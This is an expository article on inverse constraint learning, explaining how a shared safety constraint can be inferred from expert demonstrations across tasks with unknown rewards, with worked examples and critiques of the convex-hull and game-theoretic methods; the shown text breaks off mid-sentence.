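# Learning a shared safety constraint from demonstrations of many tasks with unknown rewards

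## The problem and its basic terms

Inverse constraint learning infers a safety constraint from the behaviour of experts who obey it. Suppose one driver at a four-way junction is in a hurry to turn left, another wants to turn right and prefers to go slowly, and both keep their distance from the cars around them. Nobody has written down how much distance is enough or what each driver wanted. But since drivers with such different aims both leave a gap, the gap probably has little to do with their aims, and the designers of a self-driving car that has to go straight through the same junction could learn from it.

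In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this junction as their running example of a general problem. Experts provide $k$ demonstrations while pursuing $k$ reward functions that may all differ, but they all obey the same constraint. The learner is then given a new reward function and aims to earn as much reward as possible without breaking the constraint, which it does not know. In one version of the junction example, the demonstrations contain only left and right turns while the new reward is for going straight, so the learner cannot simply copy one of the drivers.

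Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, had already posed the problem of a constraint shared across tasks. Their example is a car that must avoid an accident scene wherever it is going. They treat the constraint as separate from the reward because, if it were a penalty within the reward, an observer could not tell whether a driver swerved to avoid the penalty or because the swerve suited the trip. The penalty would therefore carry over badly to trips with other aims. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, add that learning constraints is useful in practice because people forget to state the obvious ones. For example, someone who asks a kitchen robot for toast does not think to tell it not to break the plates.

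### Rewards, costs and thresholds

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ and picks an action $a$, and it then moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. Those probabilities are the dynamics. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function $r(s,a)$ pays the agent at every step, and a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks payments that come later. The return of a policy is its expected discounted total:

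$$G_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions $c_1,\dots,c_n$ and a threshold $\xi_j$ for each. The expected total cost $J_j(\pi)$ has the same form as the return, with $c_j$ in place of $r$, and a policy satisfies the constraint if $J_j(\pi) \le \xi_j$ for every $j$. A task is defined by its reward function, and all tasks share the same dynamics and constraint. A demonstration is an expert's policy for one task, or trajectories (sequences of states and actions) sampled from that policy. Lindner and colleagues require each expert to satisfy the constraint but do not always require the expert to be optimal.

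In the driving simulation of Lindner and colleagues, a "cost" is 1 at a step where a particular bad event happens and 0 otherwise. The four costs are for speeding, getting too close to another car, colliding, and leaving the road, with thresholds of 0.2, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1 respectively. They read the collision threshold as allowing collisions in fewer than 5% of steps. A driver who is sometimes too close to another car can therefore still count as safe, provided this does not happen too often on average.

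This is a soft constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes soft from hard constraints by the threshold. If the threshold equals the lowest cost any trajectory can have, usually zero, the constraint is hard, and the agent must never enter a costly state. A higher threshold makes the constraint soft, so some trajectories can exceed it as long as others fall far enough below it to compensate. Much of the literature deals only with hard constraints, which can be described in terms of forbidden states. For soft constraints, it makes more sense to classify policies as safe or unsafe than states.

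The original papers use conflicting terms. In the work of Chou and colleagues, which comes from robot motion planning, the "cost function" is what the expert tries to minimise on a given task, so it plays the role of a negative reward. The safety constraint is a separate set of unsafe values.

### Why the safe policies form a polytope

The true safe set is the set of all policies that satisfy the real, unknown constraint. Its shape is simple when policies are described in the right way.

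The right description is the occupancy measure. For each state and action, $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. To get the total cost of a policy, one can add up costs step by step along a trajectory, or one can count how often each state and action comes up and multiply by its cost. The two must agree:

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big] = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

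The last expression is linear in $\mu_\pi$. The same argument makes the return linear too. (Liu and colleagues multiply the occupancy measure by $1-\gamma$ so that its entries sum to 1 over an endless horizon. A 0-or-1 cost then becomes a discounted share of steps, which is what lets one read a threshold as a percentage.)

Averaging the occupancy measures of two safe policies preserves safety, but averaging their action probabilities may not, because cost is not linear in the action probabilities. Suppose an agent first decides whether to enter a room and, once inside, whether to touch a hot stove, which costs 1. One policy always enters and never touches the stove. Another never enters, but would always touch the stove if it did. Both have zero cost. If we average their action probabilities, the agent enters half the time and, once inside, touches the stove half the time, so it touches the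 stove in a quarter of runs. If the agent instead tosses a coin at the start and follows one of the two policies to the end, which averages their occupancy measures, it never touches the stove.

With finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures are the solutions of a finite list of linear conditions. No entry may be negative, and the flow into each state must match the flow out of it:

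$$\sum_a \mu(s,a) = \mu_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s\,|\,s',a')\,\mu(s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

where $\mu_0$ gives the starting probabilities and $P$ the dynamics. Since the entries sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the solutions form a bounded region with flat sides, a convex polytope. Each cost constraint $\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)c_j(s,a)\le\xi_j$ slices it with one more flat cut. What remains is the true safe set, still a convex polytope. Nothing is lost by working with occupancy measures, because dividing $\mu(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives back the policy wherever the agent goes.

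Driving has too many states to count visits one by one, so Lindner and colleagues describe each state and action by a short vector of features $\mathbf{f}(s,a)$, such as speed, heading, and a flag for being too close. The feature expectations $\mathbf{f}(\pi)$ are the expected discounted totals of those features under a policy $\pi$, one number per feature. If a cost is a weighted sum of features, $c(s,a)=\phi^\top\mathbf{f}(s,a)$, then $J_c(\pi)=\phi^\top\mathbf{f}(\pi)$, which is again linear. Assuming that the cost has this form is a real restriction in a continuous environment. It is not one in a finite environment, because one can use a separate feature for every state and action, which makes the feature expectations equal to the occupancy measure.

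A method for inverse constraint learning returns an inferred safe set $\mathcal{S}$, the policies it declares safe after seeing the demonstrations, which one can compare with the true safe set $\mathcal{F}$. If $\mathcal{S}$ contains policies outside $\mathcal{F}$, following it may be dangerous. If it leaves out policies that belong to $\mathcal{F}$, following it may be wasteful. Lindner and colleagues measure the waste by the regret, which is the reward lost on a task by optimising over the inferred safe set instead of the true one. Write $V_r(\mathcal{X})$ for the highest return that any policy in a set $\mathcal{X}$ can earn under reward $r$. The regret is then

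$$V_r(\mathcal{F}) - V_r(\mathcal{S}).$$

If the regret is negative, the best policy in $\mathcal{S}$ gets more reward than any safe policy can, so it must break the constraint.

### An example with three actions

A very small CMDP shows most of the ways that learning a constraint can succeed or fail. It has one state and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0$, so a policy consists of the probabilities of three actions, A, B and C, which are also its occupancy measure. Action A has cost 1, B and C have cost 0, and the threshold is 0.5. A policy's expected cost is therefore its probability of choosing A, and the policy is safe if that probability is at most 0.5.

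Four experts each optimise a different reward under this constraint:

| Task | Reward for A, B, C | Expert's probabilities | Expected cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The possible policies fill a triangle whose corners are "always A", "always B" and "always C". The constraint cuts off the corner at A, halfway down, and leaves a four-sided figure whose corners are the four experts' policies. The experts' policies are at the corners because a linear reward over a polytope always has a best point at a corner.

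The experts on tasks 1 and 2 are saturating experts, meaning that their cost equals the threshold and they would earn more reward if the threshold were higher. With a threshold of 0.6, the expert on task 1 would play A six times in ten and earn a reward of 0.8. The experts on tasks 3 and 4 would not change their behavior, because A gives them no reward.

### Why one task is not enough

Suppose a learner sees only task 1, where the expert plays A half the time, B half the time and never C. The learner cannot tell whether C is forbidden, even if it knows the reward. C in fact has no constraint cost, but it also has zero reward on this task, so the expert would avoid it either way. Knowing the reward does help with A. A has a higher reward than B, yet the expert plays it only half the time, so a constraint must be limiting its use. Without the reward, the learner cannot infer even this, because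 an unconstrained expert who likes A and B equally could behave the same way.

A learner that treats C as forbidden loses no reward on task 1, but on task 4 its best policy earns 0 when a safe policy could earn 1.

Kim and colleagues explain why learners tend to make this mistake. Many reinforcement learning algorithms add a bonus for randomness, so their policies have some chance of visiting every reachable state. The learner then looks for the constraint that best separates its own trial policies from the expert's behaviour, and it can do this easily by forbidding every state the expert did not visit. The resulting constraint rules out everything the expert did not do, including behaviour that is safe.

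A maze experiment shows the effect. A simulated ant-like robot can walk through the walls, but each step through a wall counts as one constraint violation, and the experts avoid the walls. The ten tasks start from the left side and end at different cells in the rightmost column. A neural network trained on one task's data produced walls that do not exist, enough to block more than half of the tasks. Training ten such networks separately and averaging their outputs, or taking the maximum, did not give a reasonable map either. Only a single network trained on all ten tasks together came close to the real walls. The evidence comes from one maze and is more a comparison of pictures than a measurement, but it suggests that the tasks have to be pooled during inference rather than afterward.

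More tasks do not help much if they all lead to the same places. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) pooled twenty trajectories from two kinds of expert on a small grid with forbidden water tiles. One kind likes grass and the other likes rocks, but all of them start in the top-left corner and finish in the bottom-right. The algorithm found the water tiles, but it also marked several ordinary tiles as forbidden only because neither kind of expert had crossed them. A learner needs tasks that give some expert a reason to go to each safe place, and the number of tasks only roughly measures this.

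### Four approaches and what they take as known

Different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour, which is a second source of ambiguity. The expert who always plays B may want only B and face no constraint, or may have the reward of task 1, which favours A, and face a threshold of zero. According to Liu and colleagues, the field usually avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the rewards are observable and inferring only the constraint. Some papers, such as *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), define inverse constraint learning as recovering a constraint under a known reward. The wider sense of the term does not require the reward to be known, and the four main approaches to the shared-constraint problem differ in what they assume about the reward.

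- The convex-hull method of Lindner and colleagues accepts as safe only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour (the convex hull of a set of points is all their weighted averages), and it needs neither the rewards nor the dynamics, only safe demonstrations and known features in which the costs are linear.
- The game-theoretic method of Kim and colleagues looks for a constraint that forbids the high-reward behaviour the experts passed up, and it takes as given each task's reward and a class of candidate constraints that contains the true one, though it can learn by trial in the environment without an explicit model of the dynamics.
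- The guaranteed-set approach of Chou and colleagues keeps every constraint consistent with the demonstrations and trusts only what all of them agree on, given the task objectives, the dynamics, and a form for the constraint, such as a grid of safe and unsafe cells.
- Joint inference, as Shah and colleagues practise it, estimates the rewards and the constraint together from unlabelled trajectories, given the dynamics, the features that make up the rewards, the number of expert types, and the assumption that the constraint is a set of forbidden states.

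Later work on guaranteed sets changes the form of the constraint but still fixes that form in advance. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) replaces the grid with a fixed parameterisation, a family of shapes described by a few adjustable numbers. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) then defines a state as guaranteed safe, or guaranteed unsafe, if it is so under every setting of those numbers that fits the demonstrations.

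These differences make the methods hard to compare directly. On task 1 of the three-action example, the game-theoretic method is given the fact that A's reward is twice B's, while the convex-hull method is given only the fact that the expert plays both equally often. If the game-theoretic method then allows more on a new task, part of that advantage comes from the reward function, which someone had to specify beforehand.

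## Treating only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour as safe

The convex-hull method needs the least information of the four approaches, so it shows how far a learner can get on safe demonstrations alone. Suppose one safe driver is too close to another car in 10% of steps and another safe driver in 18%. Both drivers obey the rule about distance, whatever it is, so a driver who is too close in 14% of steps obeys it as well. The learner cannot conclude that a driver at 5% is safe. That driver looks even safer to us because we know that closeness is bad, but the learner doesn't have this information and can't exclude the possibility that the rule sets a minimum.

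Lindner and colleagues apply this reasoning to many features at once in an algorithm they call Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL).

### From demonstrations to a policy for a new task

The algorithm runs as follows.

1. For each of the $k$ demonstrations, compute the feature expectations $\mathbf{f}(\pi_i^*)$, or estimate them by averaging the discounted feature totals of sampled trajectories.
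2. Take the convex hull of these $k$ points. The inferred safe set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every policy whose feature expectations fall inside the hull, which means that they equal a weighted average of the experts' feature expectations, with weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ that are never negative and sum to 1.
3. Describe the hull by its flat sides, or facets. Each facet gives a linear inequality $\mathbf{a}_j^\top x \le b_j$, which becomes an inferred cost function $\hat c_j(s,a)=\mathbf{a}_j^\top\mathbf{f}(s,a)$ with threshold $b_j$.
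4. Combine these costs and thresholds with the new reward function, and solve the resulting CMDP with any standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithm.

Theorem 2 of the paper states that the translation into costs is exact. A policy's total cost under inferred constraint $j$ is $\mathbf{a}_j^\top\mathbf{f}(\pi)$, so the policy meets all the inferred thresholds if and only if it lies in $\mathcal{S}$. Solving the inferred CMDP therefore gives the best policy in $\mathcal{S}$. If $\mathcal{S}$ contains a policy that is optimal under the real constraint, the solution is also optimal under that constraint. The number of inferred constraints can differ from the number of real ones, which the learner does not know.

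Quickhull, a standard algorithm, finds the facets by starting with a small simplex and repeatedly extending it to points that still lie outside. It needs at least three points, so Lindner and colleagues write down the inequalities by hand for one demonstration (a single point) and for two (a line segment). Quickhull also fails if all the points lie in a flat slice of the feature space. They then find the slice with a singular value decomposition, build the hull inside it, and convert the inequalities back to the full space, adding equations that keep the policy on the slice. In practice they loosen those equations by a small $\epsilon$, so the set they optimise over can be slightly larger than the hull, and the safety proof applies only up to that margin.

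The hull of all the demonstrations can have many facets, particularly when near-optimal experts cluster together. Lindner and colleagues therefore add points greedily. They start from a random demonstration, use a quadratic program to measure how far each remaining one lies from the current hull, and add the furthest. They stop when the furthest is close enough or when the hull has a set number of points. Leaving points out can only shrink the hull, so it doesn't reduce safety. If the loop stops on distance, the best return for a linear reward $\theta^\top\mathbf{f}$ falls by at most $\lVert\theta\rVert$ times the stopping distance.

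The last step usually takes the most computation. In a finite environment, a linear program over occupancy measures can solve it. For driving, Lindner and colleagues use a random search that ranks candidate controllers first by how many inferred constraints they break, then by how badly they break them, and then by reward. With few demonstrations, the hull may be so small that the search never finds a controller inside it. They then fall back on a controller that stops before the junction, which someone has to know is safe.

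### Why every policy in the hull is safe

Theorem 1 says that every policy in $\mathcal{S}$ satisfies the real constraint. The proof takes one line. Let $\pi$ be in the hull with weights $\lambda_i$, and let $c_j$ be any of the real costs, with $c_j(s,a)=\phi_j^\top\mathbf{f}(s,a)$. Then

$$J_j(\pi)=\phi_j^\top\mathbf{f}(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi_j^\top\mathbf{f}(\pi_i^*)=\sum_i\lambda_i J_j(\pi_i^*)\le\sum_i\lambda_i\,\xi_j=\xi_j.$$

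The inequality holds because each expert's cost is at most $\xi_j$, and the last equality holds because the weights sum to 1. The learner does not need access to $\phi_j$ or $\xi_j$.

The proof uses the linearity of the costs and the safety of the demonstrations but no reward function, so the learner does not need to know the rewards and the experts do not need to be good at their tasks. Lindner and colleagues stress that a driver who dawdles and takes wrong turns is as useful for safety as a skilled one, provided that both stay within the thresholds. The guarantee holds from the first demonstration, although a hull built from one demonstration allows only policies with exactly that expert's feature expectations. Near-optimal experts matter for a separate result, that the regret goes to zero as demonstrations of varied tasks accumulate.

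### What the hull costs in the three-action example

Recall the CMDP with one state, in which a policy is safe if it plays A at most half the time. Suppose the learner sees experts 1, 2 and 3, whose probabilities for A, B and C are (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0). Expert 4, who always plays C, is missing. Mixing the three with weights $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\lambda_3$ gives

$$p_A=\tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda_1+\lambda_2),\qquad p_B=\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_1+\lambda_3,\qquad p_C=\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_2.$$

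Suppose the learner's reward is (0, 0, 1), so only C is rewarded. Since $p_C=\lambda_2/2$, the best it can do is set $\lambda_2=1$ and copy expert 2. It then plays C half the time and gets an expected reward of 0.5. Always playing C is safe and would give a reward of 1, so the regret is 0.5.

Besides losing reward, the learner incurs unnecessary cost. The other half of the time it plays A, the only action with a cost, so its expected cost is 0.5, equal to the threshold. Always playing C would have zero cost. The learner still counts as safe, because safety here means only that the cost does not exceed the threshold, but this would surprise a designer who took "safe" to mean "cautious".

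The facets explain the behaviour. The hull is a triangle, and its three sides give the inequalities

$$p_A\le 0.5,\qquad p_C\ge 0,\qquad p_C\le p_A.$$

The inequality $p_A\le0.5$ is exactly the true constraint, and $p_C\ge0$ holds for every policy. But $p_C\le p_A$ is spurious. It stops the learner from playing C more often than A, because the only expert who played C played A equally often. Adding expert 4 would remove this inequality and make the hull equal to the true safe set.

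The example also shows a small error in the paper's procedure for flat hulls. The triangle is flat because it lies in the plane $p_A+p_B+p_C=1$, but the three experts' vectors are linearly independent, so a singular value decomposition of those vectors does not detect this. The same problem can occur with any occupancy measures, because their entries always sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting one demonstration from all the others before the decomposition fixes it.

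### Why no larger set is guaranteed to be safe

By Corollary 1 of the paper, no method that learns from the same three experts can allow a policy outside $\mathcal{S}$ and keep the guarantee. For any such policy $\pi$, there are rewards, costs and thresholds under which all the experts are optimal and $\pi$ is unsafe.

To prove this, we can take the facets of the hull as the real constraints. The true safe set is then exactly $\mathcal{S}$, so $\pi$ is unsafe, while every expert still obeys the constraints. The printed proof concludes that every expert is optimal but doesn't specify for which rewards, and a policy can obey the constraints without being optimal.

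The quickest repair is to set every expert's reward to zero everywhere. All policies then earn the same reward, so every safe policy is optimal and the proof works. But optimality means little here, because the experts are indifferent to what they do. The corollary then shows only that $\mathcal{S}$ is the largest set a learner can trust if all it knows is that the demonstrations are safe. Lindner (2023) says in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that both the safety theorem and the corollary depend only on the demonstrations being safe.

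A better repair gives a stronger result. Suppose each expert is optimal for its real reward. Shrinking the safe set from $\mathcal{F}$ to $\mathcal{S}$ keeps the expert's policy and removes only alternatives that the expert turned down, so that policy is still optimal. The corollary therefore holds with the experts' real rewards, and would hold even if the learner knew them, so knowing the rewards cannot, on its own, enlarge the set of policies that are guaranteed to be safe.

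The three-action example could have a second constraint that assigns A, B and C costs of 0, 0.5 and 1, with a threshold of 0.5, which is equivalent to the spurious inequality $p_C\le p_A$. Experts 1, 2 and 3 all obey it, and each is still choosing the best allowed policy for the reward in the table. Always playing C would break it, with a cost of 1. Someone who knew all three rewards could not rule this constraint out without also knowing something about the constraint itself, for example that there is only one, or that C is harmless.

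Optimal experts do reveal something about which policies are unsafe, and Lindner and colleagues work this out in an appendix. They assume that each expert is optimal for a reward that gives at least two of the demonstrations different returns, which rules out the all-zero case. Their proof also uses rewards that are linear in the features. For each expert $i$ they define the set

$$\mathcal{U}_i=\Big\{x \;\Big|\; x-\mathbf{f}(\pi_i^*)=\sum_{j\ne i}\alpha_j\big(\mathbf{f}(\pi_i^*)-\mathbf{f}(\pi_j^*)\big),\ \alpha_j>0\Big\}.$$

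The set $\mathcal{U}_i$ contains the points reached by starting at expert $i$ and moving away from all the other experts. Under reward $i$, expert $i$ earns at least as much as every other demonstration and strictly more than at least one, so moving further in these directions earns even more. These policies must be unsafe, because otherwise expert $i$ would have chosen one of them. Lindner and colleagues argue that the union of these sets cannot be made larger without further assumptions. Policies outside both the hull and this union remain uncertain, and a learner that can ask for more demonstrations might start with those.

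In the three-action example, this construction identifies no unsafe policies. Starting from expert 1 and moving away from experts 2 and 3 would require playing C with a negative probability, and the other two starting points fail in the same way. Even "always A", which is unsafe, stays uncertain, because an expert who mixes two actions may like both equally. If the learner knew that A gives expert 1 more reward than B, it could conclude that "always A" is unsafe. Knowing the rewards can therefore help a learner identify more unsafe policies, but not more safe ones.

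### Estimating the demonstrations from trajectories

In practice a learner sees trajectories and has to estimate the feature expectations from them. An estimate that overstates an expert's cost is dangerous, because it stretches the hull towards policies that are more costly than anything the expert did. Theorem 5 limits the damage. With $n$ constraints, $k$ demonstrations and $d$ features, it states that all policies in the estimated hull exceed their thresholds by at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of trajectories per demonstration satisfies

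$$n_{\text{traj}}>\frac{d\,\log(nk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)}.$$

This count rests on a step that contains an error, which is easiest to see by deriving the bound afresh. Each step costs between 0 and 1, so the discounted cost of a whole trajectory lies between 0 and $R=1/(1-\gamma)$. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of $N$ independent quantities with range $R$ exceeds its true mean by $\epsilon$ or more with probability at most

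$$\exp\!\big(-2N\epsilon^2/R^2\big)=\exp\!\big(-2N\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2\big).$$

There are $nk$ such averages, one for each constraint and demonstration. If the chance of any one of them going wrong is at most $\delta/(nk)$, the chance that at least one does is at most $\delta$. Solving for $N$ gives

$$N\ge\frac{\log(nk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If all the averages are accurate in this sense, a policy in the estimated hull has cost $\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_j^\top\hat{\mathbf{f}}(\pi_i^*)\le\sum_i\lambda_i(\xi_j+\epsilon)=\xi_j+\epsilon$, as the theorem requires.

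The printed proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's. The exponent in this inequality contains the sum, over all trajectories, of the squared distance that changing one trajectory could move the average. The proof bounds that distance by $d/(N(1-\gamma))$, which is correct but looser than necessary. It then puts this bound into the exponent without squaring it or summing over the $N$ trajectories. Lindner repeats the step in his thesis.

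A simple case shows that the resulting inequality is false. Suppose there is one feature, equal to the cost, and $\gamma=0.9$. An agent starts with equal probability in a state where every step costs 1 forever or in a state where every step costs 0. A trajectory's total discounted cost is then 10 or 0, with a mean of 5, so it exceeds the mean by 5 half the time. The inequality bounds this probability by $e^{-5}$, which is less than 1%.

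How much this matters depends on the number of features $d$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, because the corrected count is the printed one divided by $d(1-\gamma)$. For four features, four constraints and 200 demonstrations, about the size of the driving experiment, the printed formula gives 775 trajectories per demonstration and the corrected one gives 1,937, or about 387,000 in all. These figures use $\gamma=0.9$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, where total costs can be as high as 10. With many features, the loose factor $d$ more than makes up for the missing square, and the printed count is larger than it needs to be. A 10×10 grid with five actions has 500 state-action features, so with the same discount factor the printed count is 50 times the corrected one. Theorem 5 therefore holds as stated when $d\ge1/(1-\gamma)$ and needs the correction otherwise.

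The problem is worse than a factor of 2.5 for real drivers, because nobody can watch one person drive through the same junction 1,937 times with the same aims. If the learner has one trajectory per driver and the other numbers stay the same, the smallest $\epsilon$ that the corrected formula allows is 22. That is more than double the highest possible cost, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. A soft constraint allows the total cost of some trajectories to exceed the threshold. If every trajectory stayed below it, the estimation error would not matter, because the learner could treat each trajectory as a separate demonstration.

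Lindner and colleagues also describe a more cautious construction, the guaranteed hull. It uses a confidence region around each estimate that contains the true feature expectations with high probability. The guaranteed hull consists of the points that lie in the convex hull of the true values for every possible position of those values within their regions. With one feature and two estimates of 0.2 and 0.6, each accurate to within 0.1, it runs from 0.3 to 0.5. If the confidence regions contain the true values, policies whose feature expectations lie in the guaranteed hull satisfy the real thresholds exactly, with no $\epsilon$.

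If each estimate is accurate only to within 0.3, however, the guaranteed hull is empty, because both true values could be 0.35 or both could be 0.4, and no point lies in the hull in both cases. With $d$ features and regions that extend in every direction, it is also empty for any $k\le d$ demonstrations, however small the regions are. This is because the hull of so few points is flat, and shifting all the points slightly can give a hull that doesn't overlap the first. Computing the guaranteed hull takes little time in two or three dimensions, but the time grows roughly as $k^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ in higher ones. Lindner and colleagues consider the guaranteed hull promising but acknowledge that it may be too conservative to use.

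### The objection that the learner only replays the past

Kim and colleagues call the convex-hull method elegant and credit it with not needing the rewards. But they object that it makes the learner replay what experts have already done, so it cannot meaningfully generalise and may do extremely badly on a new task.

In finite environments the objection is almost literally true. A linear reward is highest at some corner of the hull, and the corners are demonstrations. When the features are occupancy measures, every reward is linear in them. The learner could then skip computing the hull, its facets and the inferred CMDP, and run whichever demonstrated policy earns the most under the new reward. In the three-action example, the best policy in the hull was expert 2's. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best demonstrated policy gives the same results as CoCoRL when rewards and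 constraints are linear and the environment stays the same. If the dynamics change, the inferred constraints can still be useful because the learner can use them to solve for a new policy.

A learner can do something new if the features used to build the hull leave out part of what the reward depends on. The driving simulation has nine features, including one for each of the three possible exits, but Lindner and colleagues build the hull from only four, the indicators for the unsafe events. A car going straight can have the same four totals as a mixture of cars that turned, so it can lie in the hull even if no demonstration went straight. With all nine features, that car would fall outside the hull, because the total for "reached the exit straight ahead" would be zero in every demonstration and so in every weighted average. Lindner and colleagues say that the method also works with all the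 features but needs more demonstrations, and more diverse ones, to learn that the other five are harmless.

So the learner can generalise in this case because the designer told it that only four features matter to safety. Kim and colleagues supply the same kind of information about the constraint when they give their learner a class of candidate constraints. A designer could add more such information without knowing any rewards. For instance, if fewer unsafe events never make a policy less safe, then any policy with feature expectations at or below those of a hull policy is also safe, and the driver at 5% from the start of this section becomes acceptable.

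Corollary 1 answers this objection. Even if it knows the rewards, a learner that goes beyond the hull accepts some policy that would be unsafe under a constraint consistent with everything it has seen. It can go beyond the hull safely only if it knows something more about the constraint. The corollary does not reduce the regret, and a designer who has good reason to believe that C is harmless should say so rather than let the learner play A half the time. But without such a reason, the caution is justified, and the learner performs poorly on the new task because the demonstrations provide so little information about it.

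A designer can also choose to accept some risk. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) does this for a single task with observable rewards. Its algorithm, SafeQIL, balances staying conservative against making high-reward trajectories more likely, even if some of their steps might be unsafe. SafeQIL can therefore favour behaviour that the hull would exclude, but it needs a reward signal, which CoCoRL does not, and Theorem 1 does not guarantee its safety.

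## Forbidding what the experts passed up, when rewards are known

Multi-task inverse constraint learning, the game-theoretic method of Kim and colleagues, assumes that the reward function of every task is known. The convex-hull method uses only what the experts did, but when the rewards are known, a learner can also use what the experts passed up. Suppose the quickest way to clear a table is to throw the plates into the sink, but everyone carries them over by hand. If the task rewards only speed, something else must be stopping people from throwing the plates, probably a rule against breaking them.

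Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, prove a version of this inference for one task with a hard constraint. They assume that the expert's trajectory earns as much as any safe trajectory can, and compare it with a detour that departs from it for a few steps and then continues in the best safe way. If the detour earns more, at least one of its steps must break the constraint, because otherwise the expert would have taken it. The proof does not identify which step breaks the constraint, and it fails for a suboptimal expert, who also passes up many harmless rewards.

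With a soft constraint, the same argument shows only that a policy with a higher return must exceed the threshold. On task 1 of the three-action example, the argument rules out always playing A, but not playing A half the time.

As the previous section showed, knowing the rewards cannot by itself enlarge the set of policies guaranteed to be safe. Kim and colleagues therefore also assume that the true cost function, $c^*$, belongs to a class $\mathcal{F}_c$ of candidates. Many candidates may fit the same demonstrations. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), algorithms in this field are generally designed to find the smallest set of constraints that best explains the data. Kim and colleagues instead look for the cost function that best separates the expert from policies that earn more reward.

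### The game for one task

Kim and colleagues use episodes of $T$ steps without discounting, and $J(\pi,f)$ is the expected total of a function $f$ under policy $\pi$. If the cost $c$ and threshold $\delta$ were known, the learner would face an ordinary constrained problem: maximise $J(\pi,r)$ subject to $J(\pi,c)\le\delta$. A standard way to solve it puts a price $\lambda$ on the cost. The learner trains on the reward $r-\lambda c$, then adjusts the price:

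$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J(\pi,c)-\delta)\big).$$

The penalty weight rises while the policy exceeds the constraint's limit and falls when the policy is below it. The solver returns a random mixture of the policies it trained, because the best constrained policy may have to randomize among actions, as the expert on task 1 does.

When $c$ is unknown, the learner can demand to be at least as safe as the expert $\pi_E$ under every candidate:

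$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi,r)-J(\pi_E,r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{c\in\mathcal{F}_c}\ J(\pi,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\le 0.$$

The expert's own cost replaces the threshold, so nobody has to supply one. Pricing the constraint as before gives the Lagrangian form, a zero-sum game:

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{F}_c}\ \max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \min_{\pi}\ J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c).$$

The two players are both parts of the learning algorithm. In round $i$, the policy player solves the constrained problem for the current candidate $c_i$ with threshold $J(\pi_E,c_i)$, which gives a policy $\pi_i$. The constraint player then picks the next candidate:

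$$c_{i+1}=\arg\max_{c\in\mathcal{F}_c}\ \frac1T\sum_{j\le i}\big(J(\pi_j,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\big)-R(c).$$

It looks for a cost function $c$ that is high for all the learner's policies so far and low for the expert. The regulariser $R$, for example the squared length of $c$, keeps $c$ from changing sharply between rounds.

We can work through this game by hand on task 1 of the three-action example, where the rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the expert splits its play equally between A and B. Let the class contain every cost function with values between −1 and 1. The cost starts at zero everywhere, so the learner always plays A. The constraint player then maximises the learner's cost minus the expert's, which is $\tfrac12(c_A-c_B)$, and picks a multiple of $(1,-1,0)$. The expert's cost is still zero under this function, so the learner may play A no more often than B, and its best policy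 is the expert's equal split.

The learner has matched the expert but learned the wrong constraint. The true rule allows A at most half the time, while the learned rule allows A at most as often as B. On task 2, which rewards A and C, the learned rule makes the learner play B, which earns nothing there, at least once for every A. It can therefore earn at most 0.5, while a safe policy earns 0.75.

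### Why a suboptimal expert is good enough

Theorem 3.1 of the paper guarantees that some round of the single-task game produces a constraint under which the learner earns at least as much as the expert and is almost as safe. Write $\ell_i(c)=\tfrac1T\big(J(\pi_i,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\big)$ for the extra cost that $c$ assigns to the learner in round $i$, and let

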